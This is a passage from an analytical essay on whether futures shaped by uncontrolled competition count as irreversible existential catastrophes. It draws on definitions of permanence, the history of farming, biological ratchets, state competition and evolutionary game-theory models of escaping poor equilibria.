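Greaves argues that the definition should depend on expected value, but she also includes "permanent" in her preferred version, under which an event must permanently destroy a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She includes it because of a deliberately unrealistic case. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the twenty-first century, more than can be expected to live after 2200, and all of them live in unrelieved torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal.

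If the victims are numerous enough, this loses as much expected value as extinction would, so it counts as an existential catastrophe under the inequality. Greaves does not think the inequality is wrong about how bad the episode is. But the cases that worry people in practice all lower the value of the future for as long as it lasts, and one may want a definition that focuses on them. A permanence condition provides that focus but makes the definition more complicated and less general. She mentions irreversibility as a condition one might add, but does not add it.

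"Permanent" is ambiguous here. The value of history from the 2020s onwards will always be lower because of what the sadist did, so in one sense the loss lasts forever. Greaves suggests asking, for every later date, whether the event has destroyed a large fraction of the expected value from that date onwards. The sadist's episode fails this test for dates after 2200, so it does not count as permanent.

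In an evolutionary future, a loss can be permanent even if the competition that caused it is reversible. Suppose colonists race through space for a million years, use up 95 per cent of the resources within reach, and then agree to stop. Everyone afterwards is free, humane and careful, but if value is proportional to resources, everything they can ever build is worth 5 where it might have been worth 100. By Greaves's date-by-date test, the loss remains however late a date one picks. A definition that required the competition to be irreversible would exclude this future.

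A terrible outcome can also be temporary. Uploaded workers might multiply until trillions of them live in misery, and after fifty years a new world government might limit copying, with most resources still intact. Greaves's permanence condition excludes this episode, much as it excludes the sadist. Whether that is a virtue depends on the purpose of the definition, but it is surely no reason to care less about those fifty years.

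### A stated horizon

The 2021 *Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given time scale if recovery through natural processes takes "substantially longer than the time scale of interest". Ice sheets, for instance, take thousands of years to build up, so the loss of one is irreversible for anybody planning a century ahead but might not be for somebody who could plan for a million years.

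Not all environmental research follows this usage. A literature review, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found that researchers call a change irreversible either when something has come to a final end or when the change can't be reversed on a particular scale of time or space. Both kinds of scale are useful here. For example, competition might be irreversible across a galaxy but quite easy to end within one well-defended star system.

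A definition of existential catastrophe can also state a time horizon, as the IPCC's definition does, but two other parts of the IPCC's definition don't transfer. The phrase "natural processes" separates what the climate would do by itself from what people might do to repair it. That distinction doesn't apply to society, because the people who might end the competition are part of the system. Physicists can also estimate how fast an ice sheet regrows, whereas escape from an evolutionary future may come next year or never. The definition therefore needs a probability as well as a horizon. An evolutionary future is irreversible over a period $H$ if the chance of escape within $H$ is below some threshold.

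Suppose a future counts as irreversible when the chance of escaping it within a given period is below 10 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of escape in every century, the chance within a thousand years is a little under 10 per cent, so the future is irreversible over that period. Within thirty thousand years the chance is about 95 per cent. Calling this future irreversible is therefore neither true nor false unless the claim is tied to a period. The definition should also require an escape to last, because otherwise a ten-year truce would count as an escape and nearly any future would be reversible.

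The IPCC's term "lock-in" is less useful to borrow because it is so broad. The IPCC glossary definition covers any situation in which past developments determine or constrain a system's future development, which would include almost every city because of its street plan.

### Outcomes in between

Arepo (2022), a pseudonymous forum writer, argues in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* that existential-risk terms began as rules of thumb but now discourage people from doing the calculations they were supposed to summarise. "Existential catastrophe" can cover a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the Sun dies without ever spreading further, though perhaps nobody alive at the time would regard that as a catastrophe. "Unrecoverable" suggests a difference in kind where there is only a difference in probability. Nobody knows where the line between recoverable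 and unrecoverable falls, and on some assumptions about the risks ahead, the present world would already count as unrecoverable.

The objection applies strongly to evolutionary futures, many of which would be neither wonderful nor worthless. Suppose there are three that nobody ever escapes, worth 49, 51 and 95. With $\alpha$ at 50 per cent, only the one worth 49 is an existential catastrophe, although it is almost as good as the one worth 51. The definition puts the futures worth 51 and 95 in the same category, although the difference between them is a large part of everything at stake. Bostrom once proposed, as a rule of thumb, that people should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". Arepo complains that others have since treated this as a principle. Anyone who applied it strictly, and took "OK" to mean any outcome short of existential catastrophe, would see no reason to prefer the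 future worth 95 to the one worth 51.

Replacing irreversibility with expected value does not remove the problem, because $\alpha$ is also a threshold. Reporting the size of the expected loss, as well as which side of the threshold it falls on, solves this.

Arepo also argues that permanence is superfluous because most of the loss in a so-called permanent dystopia comes from premature extinction. Ord writes that such dystopias must eventually end, and that humanity would then be more likely to collapse or go extinct than to recover. The regime has kept people on Earth until something kills them, and the poor quality of their lives until then is a small loss compared with everything they could have done in space.

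That may well be right about a planet-bound tyranny, but it is wrong about Hanson's colonisation race, in which civilisation reaches the stars and may last as long as they do, but contains nothing worth having. Arepo allows an exception for a totalitarian government that rules the universe until its end, but doubts that such a government is plausible and dislikes the word "existential" for it. An evolutionary future needs no government to last that long, so the exception is more important than Arepo suggests.

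### Which meaning for which purpose

Someone deciding how much effort to put into preventing an evolutionary future should use the expected loss, without a separate test of irreversibility. A 1 or 30 per cent chance of escape then reduces the expected loss by a suitable amount without eliminating it. The loss should be measured against the future that people can bring about by acting, because measuring it against the future they expect would make a likely disaster look harmless.

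Defining "irreversible" by whether the world ever actually returns to its earlier state works for studying past changes, because historians can see what happened next. The definition is of little use otherwise, because people living through an evolutionary future cannot wait until the end of history to learn whether to call it irreversible.

"Irreversible" should mean strictly impossible to reverse only for physical limits, such as burned fuel or, in Assadi's example, groups of galaxies that the expansion of the universe will eventually cut off from each other. If we apply that standard to societies, no tyranny or competition will ever count as irreversible.

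For forecasts, the best definition of "irreversible" is a low chance of lasting escape within a stated period. Readers can then see what the forecaster is claiming and dispute the escape rate. Assadi's proposed stipulation of irreversibility calls for a definition of this kind, with the period and threshold set before anyone multiplies the probabilities.

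## Have earlier changes driven by competition been reversed?

People have often given up practices that competition spread, but it is hard to find a case in which they did so because they had gained the power to choose something better. Escaping competition requires that power. A village that stops growing wheat after several bad harvests has reversed a practice, but it has not escaped competition if hunger and hostile neighbours still determine what it does next.

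### How farming spread

People began cultivating cereals about 12,000 years ago. According to Assadi, the foragers who lost land to the more numerous farmers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Nobody could have prevented it, because Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across a continent.

Researchers can use ancient DNA to check whether farmers replaced foragers or foragers copied farmers. ScienceAlert described a British study that compared the DNA of Cheddar Man, a forager, with samples from 47 people who lived between 6,000 and 4,500 years ago, after farming had arrived. The farmers descended mostly from continental European migrants and had little ancestry from local foragers. This fits farmers displacing foragers by outnumbering them, which can happen without a war if farmers raise more children, though DNA can't show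 how much fighting was involved.

The evidence that farming made life worse comes mainly from skeletons, which suggest that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, since nobody chose it. But poor health doesn't prove that farming was a worse way to get food. The economist Samuel Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011) that the first farmers may have been sickly because they lived so close to each other and their animals. Skeletons also can't show whether people wanted to farm, and Assadi conceded in the Hear This Idea interview that there are no memoirs from the period in which people say they never did.

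### Was farming more productive?

Bowles therefore compared the food that foragers and farmers got for an hour's work. On the usual economic view, farming spread for the same reason as the steam engine, because it made labour more productive. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers*, tested this with data on recent foragers and on farmers who used only hand tools, along with some archaeological evidence. For farmers, the return per hour is

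$$c^* = \frac{K f c \mu}{H\,[\,p + s(1 + \delta d)\,]}.$$

The top of the fraction is the useful food, where $K$ is the harvest in kilograms, $f$ is the fraction people can eat, $c$ is the calories per kilogram, and $\mu$ is a reduction for the risk of bad years. The bottom is the work. $H$ is the hours spent in the fields, and $p$ is the hours of threshing, grinding and similar work for each hour in the fields. The factor $s$ adds the labour that went into grain later lost in storage or kept for seed. The remaining term accounts for the wait between work and meal, where $d$ is the average delay in years and $\delta$ is the yearly cost of delay.

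Farming is riskier than foraging because a drought can ruin a whole crop, whereas foragers can switch to another food when one is scarce. Assuming that farmers relied on two crops and foragers on nine wild species, Bowles estimated that uncertainty reduced the value of the farmers' food by 8 per cent and the foragers' by 2 per cent.

| Comparison | Farming (kcal per hour) | Foraging (kcal per hour) | Ratio |
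|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for risk or delay | 1,041 | 1,662 | 0.63 |
| One family deciding whether to farm a little | 954 | 1,628 | 0.59 |
| Groups competing over generations | 951 | 1,628 | 0.58 |

Farming returned about three-fifths as much as foraging. The estimates are rough, and the foraging figures vary widely between societies. The gap is clearly significant on one standard statistical test but narrowly misses the conventional threshold on another.

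Most of the known biases make farming look better than it was. The recent farmers had metal tools and much better crops; the grain harvested per unit of seed has at least quadrupled in the past seven centuries. Recent foragers mostly live on poor land, because farmers took the rich coasts and river valleys long ago. The main bias against farming is that the first farmers had more land to spread out on, which Bowles allowed for by raising the farming yields by about 8 per cent. The true gap may well have been larger than the table shows.

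It could still make sense to farm a little. A family that planted a few seeds gave up only its least rewarding foraging, such as hours spent on tiny wild grains. But farming more meant giving up better foraging, so by the same logic the family should have stopped there. Bowles therefore finds it hard to explain in this way why people gave up foraging almost entirely.

The better explanation is competition between groups. In a few places, unusual conditions would have made it worthwhile to live mainly by farming. Farmers moved around less, which made children easier to raise, and their numbers grew. They also had stored grain and livestock that others might steal, so they had reason to arm themselves. They could then take over their neighbours' land even if each of them worked harder for every meal. If Bowles is right, farming spread because it led to more food per acre, more children and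 more weapons, none of which guaranteed a better life.

### Retreats from farming

This took a very long time. The domestication of rice in China may have taken 5,000 years, and many populations grew small amounts of food for long periods without coming to depend on it. That left time for local retreats from farming, and Britain may have had a large one. Stevens and Fuller (2012), in *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, argue that cereal growing arrived in about 4000 BC but did not last. Between 3300 and 1500 BC, Britons lived mainly by herding. Their numbers fell, which Stevens and Fuller attribute to the climate, and cereals returned on a large scale only in the Middle Bronze Age. The argument is based on more than 700 radiocarbon dates from crop remains and edible wild plants.

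Bishop, in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, questions whether this was true of the whole of the British Isles. She examines the plant remains from Scotland in detail and proposes other explanations for the pattern. Charred grains can move between layers of soil, so a grain found among Neolithic remains may come from another period. A gap in the dates may mean that people grew less grain, or only that archaeologists have found less of it.

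The British case is not unique. Shennan and colleagues (2013), in *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe*, used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough guide to population size. They found that the arrival of farming led to a population boom and then a bust in much of central and north-western Europe. They found no link with climate, so something about the farming societies themselves may have caused the collapses, though they call this explanation speculative.

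If Stevens and Fuller are right, Britons went without much cereal farming for 1,800 years before their descendants took it up again. To anyone alive in 2500 BC, the change could have seemed permanent. Britons had turned to cattle and sheep rather than going back to foraging, and nothing suggests that they had gained any control over competition. The episode shows that a practice can disappear for a very long time, and later return, without people having escaped competition.

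### Why farmers couldn't go back

Population density is the simplest reason why most farmers never returned to foraging. To use invented numbers, suppose a valley can feed 1,000 farmers but only 50 foragers. Even if all 1,000 farmers agreed that foraging was the better life, 950 of them would have to leave or starve. The first generation of farmers was small enough to turn back fairly easily, but by the time of their great-grandchildren the population had grown too large. No one had chosen to make the change irreversible.

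A famine or an epidemic can remove this obstacle. If the valley's population falls to 50, there are enough deer and berries for everybody again. But the competitive obstacle remains. If 40 people forage and 10 keep farming, the farmers' descendants can eventually outnumber the foragers' and take the valley. The foragers could prevent this by banning farming, but they would have to enforce the ban on everyone within marching distance, which is the same coordination problem they faced at the start.

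### Ratchets in biology

Biologists have studied similar obstacles in organisms. In *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016) examined how a ratchet, a mechanism that allows movement in one direction and resists it in the other, might keep cells living in groups. Simple groups evolve easily from single cells, which suggests that they could also break up easily. The model follows a lineage that has recently begun forming groups, in an environment that sometimes favours groups and sometimes single cells.

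One kind of mutation makes a cell fitter in a group but less fit alone. For example, a tendency for some cells to die on cue can help a cluster divide, but only harms a cell on its own. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that in bad times for groups a lone cell has a fitness of 1.1 and a grouped cell has 1.0, so cells that leave do better. A mutation then adds 0.1 to fitness inside a group and subtracts 0.2 outside it. With the mutation, a lone cell has a fitness of 0.9 and a grouped cell has 1.1, so leaving lowers fitness even in conditions that used to favour it. Another kind of mutation makes further mutations less likely to turn a grouped cell back into a solitary one. Libby and colleagues found that both kinds stabilise the group, and that each can create conditions that favour the other.

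A ratchet isn't inevitable. *Adaptive evolutionary trajectories in complexity* presents a more recent model in which mutations that reduced the disadvantages of living in groups helped to preserve group life, while mutations that raised growth or survival tended to send populations back to single cells. The order of mutations also mattered, because early ones could lock a population into a complex form.

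Farming societies may have acquired ratchets of both kinds. Granaries and walled villages are useless to people who move every few weeks, so settled people would lose their value by returning to that life. After enough generations, nobody remembers which wild plants are safe to eat. These are only analogies, but they give a reason to expect that going back gets harder the longer people wait.

The other biological case is a protein, the glucocorticoid receptor. Carroll, Ortlund and Thornton (2011) explain in *Mechanisms for the Evolution of a Derived Function* that a gene for a hormone receptor duplicated about 450 million years ago. One copy largely kept the old functions. The other became the glucocorticoid receptor, which is more selective and in humans responds to the stress hormone cortisol. A rare combination of seven mutations produced this preference for cortisol, according to *Bridging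 non-overlapping reads illuminates high-order epistasis between distal protein sites*, and five of the seven changed what the receptor responds to.

Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009), in *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, tested whether the receptor could have regained an earlier function. They inferred the sequences of two ancient versions from living descendants and then made the proteins. The older version responded to several hormones and the younger one only to cortisol. Reversing the key mutations in the younger version produced a protein that did not work at all. Five further mutations, which had fine-tuned the new function, had also destabilised parts of the structure that the old function needed. Those five had to be reversed too, but reversing them first brought no benefit. Natural selection would therefore have been very unlikely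 to restore the old function, even if it had become useful again.

*A novel nuclear receptor subfamily enlightens the origin of heterodimerization* describes an epistatic ratchet as a series of key mutations that make changes irreversible. Natural selection can't reverse them because every intermediate version has to work. But the experimenters could restore the receptor's old function, because they knew which changes to make and could make them all at once. A society in a similar position might need to pass several reforms that bring no benefit until the last one is in place. Competition alone would probably never produce that sequence, but a government with the knowledge and power to carry it out might.

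### Technology and the treatment of citizens

States can also get stuck with arrangements that their citizens dislike. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, has studied this problem with Dafoe and others, notably in *Anarchy as Architect*, an article in International Studies Quarterly (2024). The theory starts from the premise that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes. States that choose uncompetitive institutions lose wars, wealth or territory to others, so "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people" (quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025).

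A new technology can therefore make people worse off even though it enlarges the range of possible societies. Suppose that every state has institutions that score 6 for welfare and 5 for strength, and that a state falls to its rivals if it is more than one point weaker than the strongest. An invention makes two new kinds of society possible. One scores 8 for welfare and 4 for strength, and the other 3 for welfare and 7 for strength. Once one state adopts the harsher system, states with the original institutions or the high-welfare system are too weak to survive. Everyone ends up with a welfare of 3, although the invention could have given everyone 8.

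MacInnes and colleagues find examples in ancient warfare. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could have them, and this elite came to dominate. Iron later made it possible to arm whole armies. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. A change in weapons, over which the elite's subjects had no say, reversed this harmful effect of competition. Without iron weapons, the elite might have stayed in power much longer.

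MacInnes presented the theory at a workshop in July 2025. Schaeffer (2025), who attended, wrote in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* of being unable to tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong". The theory's two starting claims do seem close to platitudes, and claims that general can't establish how strong the pressure is, which is the important question. States with very different institutions have coexisted for centuries, so a state can often survive without having the most competitive institutions.

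*Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports a direct rebuttal by Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who used evolutionary game theory to argue that an equilibrium that maintains welfare exists if there are only two states. This shows that competition between states does not have to erode welfare. But states may not reach that equilibrium, and for most of history there have been far more than two of them.

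Competition has also done a great deal of good. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls non-coercive competition a major force for human progress, because firms drive down one another's costs and science favours ideas that are true or useful. This fits the theory of MacInnes and colleagues, in which a new technology can just as well favour societies that are both stronger and kinder. Whether the effect is good or bad depends on the technology, which is a reason to worry about the last one, since no later technology would reverse its effect.

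### The argument from technological maturity

Assadi has the same worry, and argues that the world may run out of new modes of production (ways of making what people live on) and keep whatever arrangement suits the last one. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the historian Ian Morris makes the related claim that societies' structures and values change during technological revolutions.

The argument for a limit to technological improvement, which Assadi associates with the engineer Eric Drexler, is that the laws of nature are fixed, so most kinds of task probably have a best method. Cooling a room, for example, takes a minimum amount of energy. As people approach these limits, further improvements become smaller and eventually hardly matter. This seems right about the physics, but it doesn't show when people will reach the limits or that societies stop changing once their technology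 stops changing.

The British retreat from cereals, if it happened, is a small-scale counterexample, since no new mode of production caused it. Climate and a falling population seem to have been enough, and both could still change after technological maturity. A large enough disaster could even destroy knowledge and make technological progress start over. Several ways of doing things may also work about equally well, in which case competition would not determine which one people use.

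Deliberate decisions have had lasting effects too. Assadi mentions political constitutions and world religions, many features of which have survived for centuries although they don't seem especially advantageous. He quotes John Adams, who predicted in 1787 that American institutions would last for thousands of years and warned that if they began badly, Americans would find the right path again only "by accident". People can shape the future through the institutions they found, without a new mode of production, but those choices may then be hard to undo.

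Technological maturity would therefore remove one source of change, probably the most powerful so far, and leave the others. Competition would then also have much more time to act on whatever remained.

### The dream time

Hanson calls the present a "dream time", a brief period in which economies grow much faster than populations and selection is weak. People can keep habits and beliefs that do nothing for their survival. Assadi said in the interview that his opinion about a rebellion in Russia had very little to do with his evolutionary fitness, whereas a subsistence fisherman with wrong ideas about where the fish are will not survive long. Countries can likewise restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more energy might make them more competitive.

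Beliefs that seem to serve no purpose may still be useful. Assadi gave the example of caribou hunters in Canada who used oracle bones to decide where to hunt. The bones made their choice random, so the caribou could not learn to avoid the hunters. But he admitted that a fair test would need a list of all the beliefs people hold and a count of how many are adaptive, and nobody has such a list.

The argument that the dream time must end is partly arithmetic. An economy that grew by 2 per cent a year would be about $10^{86}$ times larger after 10,000 years, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Growth near the present rate can therefore last for only a small part of the time that civilisation might. If populations kept growing after that, income per person would fall back towards subsistence.

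It is less certain whether populations would keep growing. One argument is that groups with many children, such as the Amish, will eventually make up most of the population, but this requires enough of the children to stay in the group. A group whose couples each have four surviving children doubles every generation if they all stay, but shrinks by a fifth if only 40 per cent do. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, a research note that Assadi recommends, disputes the argument. Assadi regards the question as open. Digital minds of the kind Bostrom describes would make the return to subsistence easier, because a few could copy themselves without anyone else's agreement.

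When selection is weak, people do not necessarily choose how their societies change. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites later work in which Hanson argues that "cultural drift" could do catastrophic harm, because cultures no longer get much feedback about which of their practices serve human welfare. Dafoe has argued that people may be free to make uncompetitive choices locally and for a time, while military and economic competition still constrains the large-scale outcome. If that describes the present, the dream time gives people an opportunity to escape competition, but they have not yet taken it.

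### Did industry free anyone?

The strongest historical evidence against permanence is that the agrarian order ended. For thousands of years, most people farmed, lived near subsistence and had little prospect of anything else. Then industry transformed those societies within a few centuries, and incomes rose far above those of earlier farmers.

However, nobody chose industrialization either. Manufacturers adopted machines to undersell their rivals, and states encouraged them partly to keep up with other states. The rulers and landowners of the old order would hardly have chosen a change in which many of them lost their position. Many peasants might have welcomed the eventual result, but they had no more power to bring it about than foragers had to stop the spread of farming. Industrialization turned out much better for most people, which shows that the results of competition can improve even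 if nobody escapes it. But this is weak evidence that anyone will ever gain control of the process.

How long the improvement lasts also matters. Industrial prosperity has existed for about two centuries, or roughly 2 per cent of the time since people began to farm. If Hanson is right about the dream time, this prosperity may turn out to be a short interruption.

This sample is very small. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often an unchosen order is eventually displaced, so that every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely. Learning that industry displaced the agrarian order raises their best estimate from 50 to 67 per cent, but the range they should consider 90 per cent likely still runs from about 22 to 97 per cent. If they also count the displacement of foraging by farming, the estimate rises to 75 per cent, but the range still starts at about 37 per cent. Even this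 overstates the evidence, because it treats the two cases as independent draws from the same process, although farming had to come before industry. Both displacements also happened while major technologies remained to be discovered. Nobody has yet observed a society after technological maturity, which is the case Assadi has in mind.

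## How long can a population stay in a poor equilibrium?

Even without new technology, a population might leave a suboptimal equilibrium by chance if enough of its members happen to behave unusually at the same time. Evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how behaviour spreads among agents who respond to one another, has models for calculating how long this would take, but the results depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

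### A game with two equilibria

In a coordination game, each agent does best by matching what the others do. Suppose agents meet in pairs and earn the following.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 6 | 0 |
| You play safe | 4 | 4 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. If a share $p$ of the population cooperates, cooperating earns $6p$ on average, which beats the 4 from playing safe only when $p$ is above two thirds. The game therefore has two stable conventions: everyone cooperates, or everyone plays safe. A lone cooperator among safe players earns 4 less than they do, and a lone safe player among cooperators earns 2 less.

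The cooperative convention gives everyone a higher payoff, so it is "payoff dominant". The safe convention is "risk dominant" because playing safe is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or play safe, against whom cooperating yields an average payoff of only 3. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys what happens when, as here, the payoff-dominant convention is not the risk-dominant one.

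### How errors tip a population

Suppose ten agents all play this game with one another. In each period, every agent, without planning ahead, chooses whatever would have had the highest payoff against the whole group's choices in the previous period. If seven or more agents cooperated last period, everyone now cooperates, and if six or fewer did, everyone plays safe. Both conventions are fixed points, so the first period determines which one the group follows from then on.

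In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990), Foster and Young introduced stochastic stability to study what happens when random disturbances never stop. A state is stochastically stable if the population keeps spending a substantial share of its time there even as the disturbances become extremely rare. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), Mailath, Kandori and Rob applied the idea to a finite group of players who occasionally "mutate". The mutations can be slips, experiments, or the behaviour of newcomers who don't know the local custom. They found that continual mutations drastically reduce the number of equilibria that last in the long run. In a model Young published the same year, players see only a random sample of what others did in the last several rounds, so errors can build up over time instead of having to coincide. In games with two strategies,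 both 1993 models lead to the risk-dominant convention.

To see why, let each of the ten agents do the opposite of what it intended with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the others. The chance of at least $m$ errors in one period is

$$P(m) = \sum_{k=m}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{10-k}.$$

Leaving the safe convention takes seven errors at once, and $P(7)$ is about 0.0000091, or once in 110,000 periods. Leaving the cooperative convention takes only four, because six cooperators are too few to sustain it, and $P(4)$ is about 0.0128, or once in 78 periods. The table also gives results for a larger population and a lower error rate.

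| Agents | Error rate | Average wait to leave the safe convention | Average wait to lose the cooperative one | Share of time in the cooperative one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 110,000 periods | 78 periods | 1 in 1,400 |
| 10 | 1% | 860 billion | 500,000 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 20 | 10% | 4.6 billion | 420 | 1 in 11 million |

When errors get rarer, both conventions last longer, but the safe one's duration grows far more because leaving it takes three more errors than leaving the other. As the error rate approaches zero, the population spends almost all its time playing safe, which is why the safe convention is called stochastically stable.

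Population size matters even more. With twenty agents, leaving the safe convention takes fourteen simultaneous errors, and the wait is about 42,000 times as long as with ten. In a country of millions it would be far longer still. Weidenholzer repeats Mailath and colleagues' example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people consider inefficient but which has so many users that independent mistakes are unlikely to replace it in any reasonable time. A large population is therefore likely to keep whichever convention it starts with, and the model's long-run prediction may be of little use for predicting the next million years.

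How long this takes in years depends on the length of a "period", which is the time agents take to observe each other and respond. 110,000 periods are about three centuries if ten traders reconsider every day, but longer than the history of farming if ten clan leaders reconsider their policies once a year.

### Certain to happen, but brief

As long as errors remain possible, the ten agents will eventually leave the safe convention with probability one. But they will then cooperate for only 78 periods on average before further errors return them to playing safe. Over a million periods, they would have about nine such episodes, or about 700 periods of cooperation in total.

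"Will this population ever escape?" and "Will it be better off in the distant future?" therefore have nearly opposite answers. Weidenholzer calls equilibria like the cooperative one "medium-run-stable" because they can last a long time even though the population spends most of its history elsewhere. The safe convention is reversible over a million periods if the first departure counts as an escape, but close to irreversible if the escape has to last.

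Sometimes the better convention lasts longer. If playing safe earned 2 instead of 4, cooperating would be the better choice whenever more than a third of the agents cooperated. The population would then leave the safe convention about once in 78 periods and the cooperative one about once in 110,000, the reverse of the earlier figures. Random errors favour whichever convention takes fewer errors to reach than to leave, and that is the better convention if agents lose little when their partners let them down.

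### What if people err more when they are unhappy?

The calculation assumes that errors are equally common in both conventions. Bergin and Lipman, as Weidenholzer reports, showed that the result can reverse if the error rates differ. People who dislike their situation may well experiment more. Suppose the ten agents err 10 per cent of the time while everyone plays safe, but only 1 per cent of the time while everyone cooperates. The safe convention still lasts 110,000 periods, but the cooperative one now lasts 500,000, so the population spends about 82 per cent of its time cooperating.

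Resentment helps a population leave a poor equilibrium because resentful agents try alternatives more often. If value drift made the agents content with playing safe, and their error rate in that equilibrium also fell to 1 per cent, the wait to leave would grow from 110,000 periods to 860 billion.

Small changes to the available options can matter as much. Kim and Wong, also in Weidenholzer's survey, showed that adding an option nobody would deliberately choose can reverse the long-run prediction. In the example, this option could be sabotage, which makes a safe partner lose 200, a cooperating partner 100 and the saboteur 300. If one of ten safe players sabotages the others by mistake, cooperating becomes the better reply and the whole group switches. Leaving the safe convention then takes one error instead of seven. Sabotage that hurt cooperators more would have the opposite effect. A rare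 shock that affects everyone can therefore shift a population much faster than a coincidence of individual mistakes, but not necessarily to a better equilibrium.

Change is also faster if it can happen in stages. Weidenholzer repeats an example from the economist Glenn Ellison, in which a mouse evolves into a bat through two mutations, the first of which gives it a flap of skin. Suppose each mutation has a one in a thousand chance of happening in a given period. If a mouse with only the flap cannot survive, both mutations must happen in the same period, which takes a million periods on average. If it can survive, the mutations can happen one after the other, which takes about 2,000 periods. The glucocorticoid receptor had no such intermediate stage on the way back to its old function. Reformers who want to leave a poor equilibrium should therefore look for intermediate arrangements that can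 survive on their own.

### Neighbours

In the models so far, everyone interacts with everyone else. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) compares this with agents who interact only with a few neighbours. History largely determines what people do in a large population that mixes uniformly, but it is more reasonable to expect the errors to determine the outcome when people interact with small sets of neighbours.

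If a million agents are arranged in a circle and each plays only with its two neighbours, cooperation can spread from two adjacent agents who cooperate by mistake. Each of them has one cooperating neighbour and earns 3 on average, compared with 2 for playing safe, so both keep cooperating. The agents next to them now also have one cooperating neighbour, so they switch too, and the process continues around the circle. If the same million agents mixed uniformly, more than a third of them would have to err in the same period for cooperation to spread. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the average wait for that would be a number of periods with more than 87,000 digits.

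However, only the risk-dominant convention can spread like this. In the original game, where playing safe earns 4, an agent with one cooperating neighbour and one safe neighbour does better by playing safe, so cooperation does not spread from a pair of adjacent cooperators. But playing safe can spread from a single safe player in a circle of cooperators, provided that the agents don't all revise their behaviour at the same moment. Local interaction thus removes the long wait, but in this game it leads the population to the worse convention.

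Laboratory experiments suggest the same. Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998), in *Coordination and local interaction*, had people repeatedly play a three-player game with a payoff-dominant (better) and a risk-dominant (safer) equilibrium. Fixed groups quickly settled on the better equilibrium, whereas people who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the safer one. A follow-up, *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, also found less coordination on the better equilibrium around a circle than in closed groups, and the number of neighbours made no difference in the long run. The games were short and the stakes small, but the results suggest that people establish a risky convention more easily in a closed group, where caution cannot spread in from outsiders.

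Two other changes to the model favour the better convention. The first is to let agents choose where to play. They then leave places where people play safe and gather where people cooperate, though Weidenholzer notes that agents who are unable to move can remain stuck in the worse convention while the others prosper elsewhere. The second is to let agents copy whoever does best instead of working out a reply, which makes fear of a bad partner matter less. If two agents who cooperate by mistake happen to meet, each earns 6, more than any safe player, and the others copy them.

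This result is encouraging because the way competition spreads practices in an evolutionary future resembles copying winners more than careful calculation. But it holds only if cooperators earn more than anyone else when they meet each other, and if others can see their success.

### Selection between groups

Competition between groups can also move a population out of a poor equilibrium. In 1990, Boyd and Richerson proposed a model in which groups have settled into different stable conventions and the more successful groups replace the others. Alexiou and Cooney (2025), in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, obtained a similar result with different mathematics. Their model contains a very large number of groups, each a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Individuals who earn more than others in their group produce more copies of themselves. Groups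 also compete in pairs, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser.

In stag hunts, any amount of this conflict between groups eventually leads to cooperation everywhere, as long as cooperative groups are more likely to win. Once a group cooperates, no member gains by stopping, so the group stays cooperative on its own. Even a slight advantage in conflict can therefore accumulate.

Alexiou and Cooney's groups are so large that chance plays no part in them. In small groups, relapse is a problem. If 10,000 agents were divided into 1,000 villages of ten, each playing the original game among themselves with a 10 per cent error rate, one of the villages would start cooperating by chance about every 110 periods, but it would cooperate for only 78 periods on average. If cooperative villages win 55 per cent of their conflicts with villages that play safe, each conflict adds an average of 0.1 cooperative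 villages. A village therefore needs more than ten conflicts in those 78 periods to replace itself before it relapses. Larger villages would cooperate for longer but would take far longer to start.

The groups must also stay different from each other. A 2020 review, *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, explains why this is easier for culture than for genes. Migrants bring their genes with them, which soon blurs the genetic differences between groups, but they often adopt local customs because people conform, imitate prestigious neighbours and punish rule-breakers. A group's customs can also disappear without the group being destroyed. Boyd and Richerson's *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* showed that norms that benefit a group can spread quickly when people imitate members of other groups.

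In all these models, selection favours groups that succeed, whether or not what they do is valuable. A village might win its conflicts because its members trust each other, or because they have all agreed to work sixteen hours a day and train for war. Both count as cooperation in the mathematics. In the theory of MacInnes and colleagues, this kind of selection forces harsh but effective institutions on every state. It may move a population from one poor equilibrium to another that is equally poor but makes the population better at fighting. Even when the result is good, the population has not escaped in the full sense, since uncontrolled competition continues between groups.

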